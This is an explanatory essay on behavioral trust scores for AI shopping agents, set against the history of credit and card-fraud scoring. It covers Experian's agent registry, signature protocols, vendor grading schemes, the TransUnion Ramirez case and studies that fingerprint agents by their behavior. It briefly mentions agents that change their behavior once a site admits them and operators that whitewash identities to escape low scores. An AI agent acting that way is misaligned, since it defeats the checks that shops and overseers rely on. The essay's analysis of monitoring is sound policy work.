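# What the history of credit and fraud scoring teaches about behavioral trust scores for AI agents

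## How a behavioral score works

A behavioral score is a number that a company computes from records of what a person, firm or program has done, in order to predict what they will do next. The best-known example is the credit score. Large US retail stores and finance companies began using credit scoring in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks and card issuers were using it too, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Card networks later began scoring individual payments for signs of fraud.

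Companies have begun to score AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions such as browsing or buying on someone's behalf. One of these companies is Experian, a credit bureau, which collects payment records from many lenders and sells reports and scores based on them. Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce* describes the company's registry of agents with trust scores, which merchants can use to approve, challenge or block an agent. Like a credit score, a behavioral trust score assumes that past conduct is a fair but never certain guide to future conduct.

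### From a payment record to a refusal

A credit score predicts a narrow outcome. Equifax, another bureau, describes the FICO score it sells as an indicator of how likely a consumer is to fall more than 90 days behind on payments in the next 24 months. Income and honesty affect the score only to the extent that they show in the consumer's credit record.

FICO, the company that designs the score, builds its model from two copies of the same people's credit files, taken 24 months apart. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that modelers use the later copy to sort people into good and bad payers, and the earlier one to find facts that might have predicted the difference. They keep the facts that best separate the two groups and test them on files they had set aside. The information in the files comes from lenders and other billers, courts, collection agencies, and the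 credit bureau's own log of who has asked to see each file. The Federal Reserve Board reports that payment history accounts for about 35 percent of the FICO score's predictive accuracy, debt for 30 percent, length of credit history for 15 percent, and types of credit and recent borrowing for about 10 percent each.

The method fails for people who have barely borrowed. Their record, called a thin file, has too little history to support a reliable score. FICO examined consumers whose files held only unpaid collections or adverse court records, with no credit account. Over the next 24 months, 18.8 percent of them built up enough repayment history to be classed as good or bad payers. Lenders had probably checked these consumers with special care before lending to them, so FICO did not treat them as representative of the other 81.2 percent.

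The simplest form of the finished model is a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each fact. Here is a small one with invented numbers, filled in for one applicant.

| Characteristic | Applicant's record | Points earned | Points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Several late payments, some recent | 20 | 60 |
| Credit use | Over 90 percent of her card limit | 10 | 45 |
| Account age | Oldest account nine years old | 25 | 35 |
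| Total | | 55 | 140 |

The lender's cutoff, the lowest total it accepts, is 80, so it refuses her. It uses the points she missed to choose the reason codes for its refusal letter, which are short standard statements of what lowered a score. Strength in one row can make up for weakness in another. If she used less than half her limit and earned the full 45 points for it, her total would be 90 and the lender would approve her despite her late payments. A loan officer with a fixed rule against late payers would have refused her in both cases.

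She could also reach 90 by moving her card balance to a lender that does not report to the bureau, though she would still owe the same amount. This is gaming, which means raising one's score without becoming more reliable.

Why 80? Behind most scorecards stands a logistic regression, a statistical model that works with the logarithm of the odds, here the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Points are a convenient rescaling of that logarithm, so a fixed number of points multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose that a total of 80 corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, and that every 25 points doubles the odds. Then for a score *s*:

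odds(*s*) = 20 × 2^((*s* − 80)/25)

At 55 points the odds are 10 to 1. Suppose the lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $2,000 on a default. It breaks even at 20 to 1, so it set the cutoff there. A competitor that loses only $1,000 on a default breaks even at 10 to 1, so it can lend to an applicant with 55 points whom the first lender would reject. The Federal Reserve Board likewise found no universal threshold among real lenders, because each lender decides how much risk it will bear.

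By the same arithmetic, ten of every eleven applicants with 55 points would have repaid, but the first lender turns away all eleven. Each of the ten is a false positive, an honest party or transaction that the scoring system wrongly flags as bad. FICO's figures are less lopsided, but they also show that most accounts in the lowest-scoring group did not go seriously bad. Among new accounts that lenders opened for people scoring below 520, on a scale from 300 to 850, about 40 percent did, compared with under 1 percent for scores of 760 or more. Lenders may, however, have picked those low-scoring borrowers for other strengths.

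A gate is a rule that admits, challenges, limits or blocks a party according to its score. The simplest gate is a cutoff, but gates can have more than two outcomes. For example, a lender may charge more to an applicant with a middling score, and a website may ask a middling agent for further proof of who sent it.

### Credit scores and fraud scores

A credit score concerns a person the lender has identified, and it can take up to two years to learn whether the prediction was right. A fraud score estimates whether a single payment comes from the cardholder or from a thief with the card number, and it has to be ready while the customer stands at the till. Visa says its system analyzes 400 attributes per payment in under a millisecond. In a case study, Visa (2024) puts the number of attributes at more than 500 and adds that the system scans two years of account history.

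The larger difference is that a card thief watches which payments go through and changes tactics, whereas people who default on a loan have often just run out of money. Lenders and bureaus can therefore use a credit model for a couple of years before they re-estimate it, and such models have held up well through changing economic conditions. Fraud models go stale much faster, as Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *SR-Fraud* when they replayed nine weeks of real payments through several detectors. Their own system used a language model to compare each payment with the user's recent behavior, rated the payment from 1 to 5 before settlement, and treated a rating of 4 or above as a block.

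In the eighth week there were 235 confirmed frauds, compared with 38 to 103 in each of the other weeks. One coordinated attack of small payments accounted for 206 of them. A conventional statistical model, trained before the attack, missed much of it. Periodic retraining raised the share of the attack that the model caught by only about 9 percentage points, while the system that looked at recent behavior caught about 42 percentage points more than the original model.

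Retraining helped so little partly because it takes time to learn which payments were fraudulent. A payment usually counts as fraud only once the customer has disputed it, and the test allowed two weeks for that. Nobody can dispute a blocked payment, since the charge never went through, so Tan and colleagues had to estimate their wrong blocks from similar payments that had been let through. This gap in the data can start a feedback loop, in which a score changes the behavior or data from which later scores are computed. Lenders have the same gap, because they never see whether an applicant they refused would have repaid them.

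Agent scoring borrows from both credit and fraud scoring. A registry that builds up a score over months resembles a credit file, while checks on a live visit to a shop look more like card-fraud scoring. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Experian's scheme has also added these live checks. DataDome, a bot-detection company, does the monitoring and says it needs under two milliseconds per agent session.

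### Who scores whom

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 names the parties in credit reporting. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide by the privacy group EPIC, lists them as consumers, furnishers who send in data, consumer reporting agencies (the bureaus), and users who request a report to evaluate someone. The same four roles appear in card payments and, with one gap, in agent scoring.

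| Role | Loan application | Card payment | Agent at an online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored party | The applicant | The payment, and through it the cardholder | Unsettled |
| Data supplier | Lenders, courts, collection agencies | Banks and merchants on the network | Session monitors such as DataDome |
| Scorer | A bureau, often with a FICO model | Visa | Experian |
| User of the score | The lender | The bank that issued the card | The shop |

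The same firm can both supply data and use scores, as lenders do. A shop that reports an agent's bad behavior may later consult the score that its report lowered.

The firm that computes a score does not make the decision. Credit bureaus do not approve loans, and Visa leaves the rules for declining a payment to the card-issuing bank. A customer who contests a refusal therefore has to deal with at least two firms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the private threshold each party sets before it hands over a task. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

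### What receives the score

A loan applicant is one person with one name and date of birth, but an agent is made up of several layers, and a bad mark could be recorded against any of them.

A person asks a shopping assistant to buy two concert tickets. She is the principal, the person or organization an agent acts for. The company that runs the assistant is the operator. The assistant combines a model, perhaps licensed from another firm, with a harness, the program that turns the model's outputs into clicks, keystrokes and tool calls. The operator starts one copy of the assistant for her request, and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that thousands of copies with the same configuration may be running at once. Her copy reloads the seating plan forty times a minute, and the ticket shop flags it.

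If the mark goes to the model, it also hurts every other operator that uses the model, including those whose harnesses limit reloading. A mark on the harness is fairer if the fault lies there, but the shop sees only page requests and can hardly tell whether it does. The running copy certainly misbehaved, but it ceases to exist when the errand ends. The operator has a legal name and can fix the fault, but a score at that level combines all of its products and customers. A mark on the principal would penalize a party that never chose the reloading rate.

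Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, faced this difficulty when designing a reputation system for people and agents who contribute to open-source software. They want such a system to distinguish at least the model family, the deployed version, the surrounding agent or wrapper, and the operator. Otherwise a trustworthy operator may take the blame for someone else's risky wrapper. Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an agent faithfully carries out its human's malicious instruction and its reputation suffers when the human's should.

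In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions and timings of agents built on 14 models as they browsed and shopped. Within one harness, a classifier could identify the model from these records with an F1 score of up to 96 percent, a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. A shop that tries to identify a model by its behavior may therefore be recognizing a specific combination of model and harness.

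Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose assessing the whole deployment at a stated time: the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the accountable owner. They reason that the same product poses a very different risk with live credentials than in a test environment with read-only access. They also choose not to reduce the result to a single number. The whole deployment is probably the most accurate unit for prediction, but it limits how much history a score can use. A model update can void the assessment, and few deployments will go 24 months without one, so a score with a credit-style window of that length would almost always have little history to draw on.

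People want a score to predict behavior, but they also want bad marks to fall on someone who can pay or change. Because agents are not legal entities, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "identity binding", a verified but not necessarily public link from an agent to a person or company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identity and argue that law will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. In their example of twins, if Anna is always punished for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. Thin identity may be mostly enough for a shopping assistant, since an operator that loses sales can rewrite the assistant's harness, but it is less useful for an agent that runs for weeks with little supervision.

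Lenders and card networks rarely had to ask what kind of thing they were scoring, but they still matched records to the wrong people and refused customers without a usable explanation. Some of these failures came from the circumstances of human borrowers, and others came from scoring itself. Which of them recur when lenders and card networks' methods are used to score software?

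## Experian's Agent Registry and other trust scores for agents

By late 2026 several companies were scoring agents, but they differed widely in what they measured, how much they published and who they thought should act on the result. Agent Trust, from the credit bureau Experian, most resembles a credit bureau, and not only because of who runs it. Experian (2026) announced it on April 30 as a "Know Your Agent" framework. The phrase adapts Know Your Customer, the identity check a bank makes when someone opens an account. In the industry, Know Your Agent means checking who an agent is, whom it acts for and how it has behaved.

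### From a verified shopper to a score

Experian gives the example of a shopper who asks her agent to find the best noise-cancelling headset for a trip. The agent compares products, chooses a Bose headphone and prepares the order, which she approves. According to its product page, Experian confirms her identity and payment method, and links her, her device and her agent in a lasting record called Human-to-Agent Binding. It also checks the order against what she authorized, including the amount and the merchant. The shop receives an Agent Trust Token, which combines identity, consent and fraud risk into a signal for this one transaction, and feeds the token into its existing fraud system.

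In the Agent Registry, Experian maintains what it calls "dynamic trust scoring" of agents, which draws on their behavior over time. A token and a score could therefore conflict. For example, a real customer with a valid card may be using an agent that has caused trouble at other shops, and the shop then has to decide which fact matters more.

Partners enforce the scheme, including Cloudflare, whose network carries about 20 percent of the world's internet traffic by Experian's account. Cloudflare applies it at the network edge, on servers that a request passes through before it reaches the shop's own. *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, an essay from the technology analyst firm theCUBE Research, reports that two of Cloudflare's competitors have since joined, Akamai in May and Fastly in July. Enforcement at the edge spares the shop unwanted traffic. But unlike a lender,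 which has the application on file when it turns down a loan, the shop may never see a refused request, so its staff may have little to look at when a customer complains.

### What Experian discloses

In the announcement, Experian says only that it bases the scores on "behavior and other risk signals". Peters (2026), in *Experian Agent Trust™*, a blog post by the company's chief innovation officer, adds only that the registry evaluates behavior continuously. On these pages, Experian does not disclose which actions lower a score, by how much, how long a bad mark lasts, or the scores' error rate. By contrast, FICO guards its formula but tells borrowers roughly how much weight payment history carries.

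Experian also does not describe any way for an operator to see its agent's score, correct a wrong entry or appeal. It does promise an auditable record for disputes, but this is for the merchant's own teams to use in compliance reviews and chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses after a customer complains. Experian promises consumers "visibility and control" over their agents' interactions but does not explain whether this extends to the score. The company may well handle complaints privately, as most suppliers do, but these pages give no contact for someone whose agent a shop has turned away.

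It is also unclear whether the registry scores each customer's copy of an assistant or the whole product. The binding attaches to one person's agent on one device, which suggests a separate score for each copy. But Experian tells merchants they can use the scores to approve "known-good agents", which sounds more like a score for the whole product. If each copy has its own score, each copy's history in the registry is largely a record of one person's shopping, which is relevant to whether US credit-reporting law applies to it.

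### Signatures without scores

A shop can identify who sent a request without using a trust score. Web Bot Auth is a set of proposals for doing this with cryptographic signatures, and Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains the method. An operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other in a directory. Its agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and altering the signed parts of a request invalidates its signature.

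Web Bot Auth stops there and leaves reputation out of scope. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, now backs it. The essay from theCUBE Research praises the decision to leave out reputation as "the best piece of architecture in this space" and reports that Amazon's web firewall, Akamai and Vercel already use the signatures to control agent traffic.

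Visa and Mastercard both built their own protocols on Web Bot Auth. Visa announced its protocol, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an approved agent signs its request and indicates that it intends to look at or buy a product and whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant. It can also include payment details. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks it against the agent's public key.

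Visa approves or rejects agents through its own Know Your Agent process before they reach the shop, and it keeps a registry of those it has approved. Visa's *Security and Trust* mentions the process but doesn't give the criteria. Visa also gives agent purchases their own transaction identifiers so that the card-issuing bank can apply different risk rules. The bank still decides whether to authorize each purchase, as it does with other card payments.

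A valid signature identifies an agent's operator but does not show whether the agent's behavior is acceptable. If the assistant that reloaded a ticket shop's seating plan forty times a minute had signed every request, the shop would know which operator to complain to, but it would still have to decide whether forty is too many. For agents that do not sign, a shop has to rely on clues such as behavioral fingerprints, patterns of actions and timings distinctive enough to identify the software behind them. Many shops will probably get both signature checks and scores from the same supplier, since Cloudflare checks Web Bot Auth signatures and also enforces Experian's scheme.

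### A grade from HUMAN Security and a formula from Microsoft

HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, began by arguing that trust "is not a score, a label, or a rule" in *AgenticTrust* (2025), the launch post for its agent-monitoring product. An agent that behaves well today may become a liability tomorrow, and some agents change their behavior once a site has let them in. The company concluded that a site should keep deciding whether to trust an agent throughout its visit, based on what the agent is doing.

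Yet the dashboard in that same post showed a trust level beside each agent. By September 2026, HUMAN was grading every agent it observes as High, Medium or Low, according to *Evaluating AI Agent Trust* (Guhathakurta, 2026) on the company's blog. The argument and the grades are compatible if the grades change fast enough, and HUMAN says it monitors agents continuously and updates the grades. But its customers use the grades as labels when they set standing permissions for actions such as creating an account or checking out.

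HUMAN starts every agent at Medium. An agent that signs each request, as ChatGPT does, can rise to High, though misconduct can lower its grade even if it keeps signing. HUMAN gives a Low to agents that have a history of abuse, are easy to impersonate or have "limited market adoption". The last rule is like marking down a borrower for having a thin file, or little credit history. It seems inconsistent with starting every agent at Medium, since every new agent has limited adoption. It could also trap a small operator whose low grade deters the users it needs to improve that grade.

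In *About agent trust levels*, HUMAN Security advises operators who want a better grade to complete cryptographic verification and contact the company, keep their identity signals consistent, and stop bypassing security controls. This is more guidance than Experian offers on its public pages, but it doesn't give operators a way to contest a grade.

Microsoft's score is for use inside a company, on the company's own agents. It belongs to a free set of programs, which Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presented in April, that check each action an agent attempts against the company's rules. The score runs from 0 to 1000, and Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives the formula:

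score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behavior + 0.15 × identity

Each component also runs from 0 to 1000. Compliance reflects the share of actions that obeyed the rules, and task success reflects how often the agent finished its work without errors. The behavior component falls when the software detects something odd, such as a burst of activity or the use of an unexpected tool. Identity depends on valid credentials and a verified sponsor, the person who is accountable for the agent.

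An operator can use the formula to calculate how much a mistake will lower an agent's score. Each rule violation takes 50 points off compliance, which lowers the total by at least 17.5. Under Microsoft's suggested settings for a general business, an agent needs 600 points to send email, and a newly registered agent with a verified sponsor starts at exactly 600. A single violation would therefore remove a new agent's email access, and the agent would need about two days to regain it at the stated recovery rate of 10 points a day. If an agent drops below 500, the software restricts it to reading and alerts its owner, and someone has to review the case within 24 hours. The software also logs a reason for every score change.

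Because Microsoft published its method, outsiders can also find inconsistencies in it, which they could not do with Experian's registry. The guide's sample report lists components of 900, 700, 650 and 800 with a total of 750, but the formula gives 772.5. The guide puts the line between "standard" and "probationary" agents at 500, while Microsoft's *Advanced trust and behavior* puts it at 400. In the guide, a sponsored agent starts at 600, but in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on Microsoft's community site by mosiddi (2026), new agents start in the lowest of four privilege levels, for scores under 400. Much of this may be untidy documentation, and companies can change the thresholds anyway.

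Microsoft also has an easier task than a bureau, because a company that scores its own agents can see everything they do and can switch them off. A bureau scores other people's agents from the outside, and some of those people would study a published formula to beat it.

### A draft standard modeled on credit bureaus

None of these scores means anything outside the system that produced it. Chris Hood, of the company Nomotic, has proposed a common format, AGTP-TRUST, in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026). It is a companion to AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents. Version 03, dated October 30, 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. The IETF has not adopted it, and it expires in May 2027 unless Hood renews it.

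Hood deliberately models his draft on the credit bureau. An agent's permanent identifier replaces the Social Security number, and signed records of its actions replace the payment history. Each scoring company, or issuer, keeps its own formula, as FICO does. Hood invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion by name to become issuers, and he counts their dispute and correction processes among the strengths they would bring. US law requires the bureaus to run those processes, but the draft doesn't require them for agents, so an operator with a complaint would depend on whatever its issuer chose to offer.

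The score runs from 0 to 1. A 0 means that an agent has proved untrustworthy, 0.5 means that there is too little evidence either way, and issuers should rarely award a 1. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. This treats newcomers better than a lender who refuses anyone with a thin file, but an agent that has sunk to 0.30 could raise its score by dropping its identity and registering again, a trick known as whitewashing. Hood asks for proof of identity at the highest of his three trust tiers, but control of a web domain, which is cheap to register, can be enough.

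Hood puts the identity tier and the conduct score in separate fields, while a single grade like HUMAN's combines them. An agent with a well-verified identity can score 0.30 for poor conduct, and another can score 0.85 even though its operator has only asserted its identity.

Issuers may break the score down into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Strength of the evidence for the agent's identity | Left to the issuer |
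| Attestation | Technical evidence about how the agent's software is running | Left to the issuer |
| Behavioral history | Attempts to exceed permissions or budgets, refused delegations, length of service | Open item |
| Peer reputation | Reports from other agents and authorities | Reserved, with no protocol yet |
| Compliance | Response to policies, audits and revocations | Open item |

So the dimensions that depend most on conduct are the least developed. In Hood's example, an agent has 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioral history and 0.85 for compliance, with no value for peer reputation. The average is 0.825, but the overall score is 0.78, which is allowed because issuers may weight the dimensions as they like. Hood advises against a plain average because high scores on other dimensions could obscure a weak identity. But a shop that received this score could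 not tell how the issuer had calculated it.

Hood recommends that issuers publish their algorithm, weights and refresh schedule, but an issuer that kept all of this secret would still comply with the draft. The draft does require issuers to sign every score, so a shop could be certain where a score came from without knowing whether it was any good.

The draft also limits how old a score may be when a shop uses it. It suggests a maximum of 24 hours when an agent only looks something up and 30 seconds when it makes a purchase, though shops may choose other limits. Hood advises issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. Under the suggested limit, an issuer that did no more than this would have a fresh enough score for only 30 of every 300 seconds. The limit protects against someone presenting an old score, but age is measured from when the issuer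 computes the score, so one computed ten seconds ago from month-old records counts as fresh.

Hood has a commercial interest in the subject, since Nomotic makes software that scores agents. Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust* describes a score that starts at 0.5 and loses as much from one violation as it gains from five successes. The company wants to stop agents from building up trust through many harmless actions and then using it to take a harmful one. If every success counts the same, though, an agent that broke a rule in one of every ten actions would still gain trust, because nine successes outweigh one violation.

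### The case for scores and the case against a bureau

Scores might help shops tell honest agents from abusive ones. An honest agent comparing prices and a scraper copying a catalog both load many pages quickly, and an agent logging in for its owner can look like a thief trying out stolen passwords. Shops lose customers if they block all automation and invite abuse if they allow all of it. They also can't rely on the names that programs give themselves. Guhathakurta reports that HUMAN found 5.7 percent of the traffic presenting itself as an AI crawler or scraper was spoofed. In their paper on delegation, Google DeepMind's Tomašev and colleagues propose a wider use for reputation, tying an agent's authority to its record so that a proven agent could do more with less supervision.

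The amount of agent traffic is hard to judge from growth rates, which can be very high when the base is near zero. Experian cites Adobe's figure of a 693 percent rise in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites over the holiday season, and HUMAN puts the yearly growth of agent traffic across the web at 7,851 percent. A figure from the British retailer John Lewis is more useful because it includes the starting point. AI agents' share of searches rose about eightfold in the year to September 2026, from 0.3 percent to 2.5 percent. In a 2026 Experian survey, 31 percent of consumers had used AI tools to shop and transact online. Growth has also not been smooth. OpenAI scaled back the checkout it had built into ChatGPT, partly because of a lack of trust, according to a comment quoted in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*.

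On September 22, 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, also warned in a report that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They worried about agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, or that steer people toward payment methods with weaker protection. A month later, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal agents operating inside customers' accounts.

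The six banks support agentic commerce in principle, and their main concern is for the customer. They found that people fear their agent will buy the wrong thing or overspend, and don't know whom to turn to if it does. A trust score built for merchants only partly addresses these concerns. Experian's check of the order against the customer's authorization would catch an agent that spent too much, but not one that stayed within its limits and chose a poor product because a merchant had influenced its recommendations. Merchants also have no reason to lower an agent's score for buying from them. The banks want to discuss other remedies with policymakers, including disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction and more openness about how agents make decisions.

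They also want different systems to work together. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard had announced a framework for this on September 10. According to Forkast, it aims to trace operators across networks, share certification requirements and monitor transactions continuously. An honest operator would no longer have to prove itself separately to each network. But if the networks also shared their bad marks, one network's mistake could count against an agent on all the others.

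The essay from theCUBE Research argues against a bureau for agents. A private company keeps a file on an agent and computes a score by a method that outsiders cannot inspect, and the agent's ability to do business depends on the result. Limiting the power of credit bureaus over people took fifty years and several laws, while the agent registries have appeared in about eighteen months with no comparable rules. The essay's central question is what recourse an operator has when a registry downgrades its agent, and in whose courts. Experian's public pages describe no recourse, which supports the objection. The essay's assumption that the registries will be "accurate enough" is too generous, because Experian has published nothing that would let anyone check.

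The author would replace the single score with five separate grades. Identity covers who is acting, authority covers on whose instructions and within what limits, and conduct covers past behavior. Control covers who runs the underlying systems and under which country's law, and recourse covers who answers when something fails. An agent might get 3 for identity, 2 for authority, 2 for conduct, 1 for control and 0 for recourse, and each shop would set its own minimum for each grade. A shop that cares about recourse would see the 0, which a scorecard's total would hide. The author would also bar any company from both supplying the evidence for a grade and issuing it.

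The essay also presents the author's own venture, Agentcy Labs, as the supplier of the control grade and part of the recourse grade, and it invites partners to get in touch. The criticism of Experian does not depend on that venture, but the claim that the market lacks exactly these two grades deserves some suspicion.

Under the proposed alternative, agents would carry signed credentials that any shop could check without asking a registry, instead of having a file at a bureau. But an operator has no reason to present a credential that records its agent's misconduct. Credit files are useful to lenders largely because borrowers cannot remove their late payments. To address this, the essay proposes a public log of revoked credentials, which would also let an operator see and challenge a downgrade. Before revoking anything, someone would still have to collect reports of bad behavior, decide which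 to believe and match them to the right agent, which is most of what a bureau does.

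## Matching records to the right party: TransUnion's false alerts and agent fingerprints

A score is useful only if the records behind it belong to the party it describes. Credit bureaus usually match records to people by several details, such as name, address and date of birth, but the bureau TransUnion used only names in one product.

### A match on first and last name

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals that businesses generally may not deal with. In 2002 TransUnion began selling an add-on to its credit reports that checked each customer against this list. The add-on compared only first and last names, and if both matched, the report carried an alert calling the customer a "potential match".

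Suppose a man on the list shares his name with 1,000 other adults. A name check flags any of them who applies for credit. If the check also required the same date of birth, and the 1,000 birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, the chance that any of them still matched would be only about 5 percent.

On February 27, 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. The couple had agreed on a price when the dealer ran a credit check, and his report came back with the alert. A salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, saying he was on a "terrorist list," so his wife bought it in her own name. The next day Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, and the company sent a copy that left out the alert. It told him about the match in a second letter, which lacked the legally required summary of rights. He consulted a lawyer and canceled a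 trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had mailed a similar letter during about seven months of 2011. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires bureaus to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A jury sided with the class and awarded each member about $7,300, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

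The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment five to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Both sides had agreed that TransUnion sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of the class members in those seven months. The majority compared these members' injury to defamation and let them sue. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but the majority thought calling someone a potential terrorist does much the same harm as calling them a terrorist.

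The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files but had not proved that anyone outside TransUnion saw it. The majority compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. Because they had shown no concrete harm, they could not sue for damages in federal court.

The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that everyone in the class had asked TransUnion for a copy of their file, which people usually do when they are planning a purchase that involves a credit check. Many of their reports had probably gone out before or after the seven months. The majority called this a serious argument but wanted evidence about the actual people. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the court's three liberals, argued in dissent that Congress had given consumers a right to sue over false reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021). Justice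 Elena Kagan wrote in a separate dissent, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, that the court had never before turned away a specific group of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue.

The ruling gives a credit bureau less reason to correct its files early, because it is unlikely to owe damages in federal court for a wrong entry until it sends that entry to someone. By then, the customer may already be trying to buy a car.

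The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, reported to Congress in December 2012 on how common errors in credit reports are. In its study, about 1,000 consumers reviewed their reports from all three large bureaus with an expert's help and disputed the errors they found. Roughly one in four found an error that might affect their score, and one in five got at least one report changed. For about one in twenty, the corrections were large enough that they might have qualified for cheaper credit. These figures cover errors of every kind, from a misreported late payment to a stranger's account. The one-in-five figure may also include people whose disputed entries were accurate, since a bureau must delete a disputed item it cannot verify in time.

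The study's method would suit agents well, because an operator can log everything its agent does and wouldn't have to rely on memory, as a consumer does when checking whether she paid a bill late in 2009. The operator could compare the log with a registry's file if it had access to that file.

### Recognizing an agent by its behavior

An agent has no date of birth to check, so if it doesn't sign its requests, a website has to identify it by its connection, browser and behavior. To capture behavior, the site adds a small script to its pages that records each click, scroll and keystroke and when it happened. Researchers send known agents through the pages many times, label each recording with the agent that made it, and train a classifier to tell the agents apart. The classifier then assigns each new visit to the known agent it most resembles.

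The differences between agents and people, and among agents, can be quite visible. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and sent seven agent products through it about 1,000 times each to book flights, shop and post in a forum. They had 56 students do the same tasks. The students' mouse pointers traveled across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet pasted text into forms. Manus typed with barely a thousandth of a second between keys, and Skyvern often typed an entry, deleted it and typed a variant.

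A classifier trained on these habits almost never confused one product with another, or with a person. A classifier that saw only browser details, such as screen size and installed fonts, did much worse. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude and the open-source agent Browser Use all had the same browser details. Those details belonged most often to Atlas in the training data, so the classifier labeled some visits by the other two as Atlas. TransUnion's software made a similar mistake when it treated different parties as one because they shared the few details it compared.

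In the most impressive result, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst told six agents apart from one another and from human volunteers with 100 percent accuracy (*Whose Agent Are You?*). They recorded how each visitor connected to the site and what it did there, and the behavior mattered more. The connections of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so alike that a classifier using only connection data never identified Gemini correctly. They also tested three conventional web crawlers, which run no scripts on a page and so left no behavior to record, but their connection data was enough to identify them.

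The 100 percent comes from a narrow test. Each agent visited one website 30 times, with one set of instructions, and went through the same seven pages in the same order. The researchers designed some pages to be confusing, for example by hiding a button until the pointer passed over its panel, which probably brought out differences that an ordinary shop would not. Finding no errors in 210 visits is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4 percent, so a shop with 100,000 agent visits a day could mislabel as many as about 1,400 of them. Kang and colleagues did not test later versions of the agents, and they point out that two agents with identical underlying systems would look like one.

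Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. Its score using behavior alone fell from nearly 100 percent to between 63 and 80 percent. Adding browser details brought the score back above 93 percent. But the agents had used the same few laboratory laptops for every task, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the laptops.

### Which model is behind the agent

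The classifier in both of those experiments identified products. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify the model inside the product, and their best F1 score was 96 percent. They gave their 14 models four sets of tasks, two answering questions from Wikipedia and two shopping on Amazon. They computed 41 features from each visit, such as how far down a page the agent scrolled and the average pause between clicks, and found that pauses were the most informative.

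The F1 score combines two rates. Precision is the share of visits labeled as model A that really came from model A, and recall is the share of model A's visits that the classifier labeled correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose model A makes 100 visits, and the classifier labels 90 visits as model A's, 72 of them correctly. Precision is 80 percent, recall is 72 percent and F1 is about 76 percent. If a bureau built its files from these labels, model A's file would contain 18 visits by other models, and 28 of model A's visits would be in other models' files.

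This invented case is close to the typical result. The 96 percent was for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was between 73 and 79 percent, depending on the tasks, and the worst result was 45 percent. Guessing would give about 7 percent, so the method clearly works, but a credit bureau could not stay in business if it put that many payments in the wrong files.

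The scores also fell as the number of candidates grew. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached about 97 percent with two models to choose from, but only 74 to 78 percent with 14. A real shop would have to distinguish many more than 14 combinations of model and harness.

The drop to near chance in an unfamiliar harness came from a test with six models and two harnesses. A classifier scored about 80 percent on the harness it was trained on and between 10 and 21 percent on the other, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74 and 81 percent. A bureau can therefore handle several harnesses if it has recordings from each.

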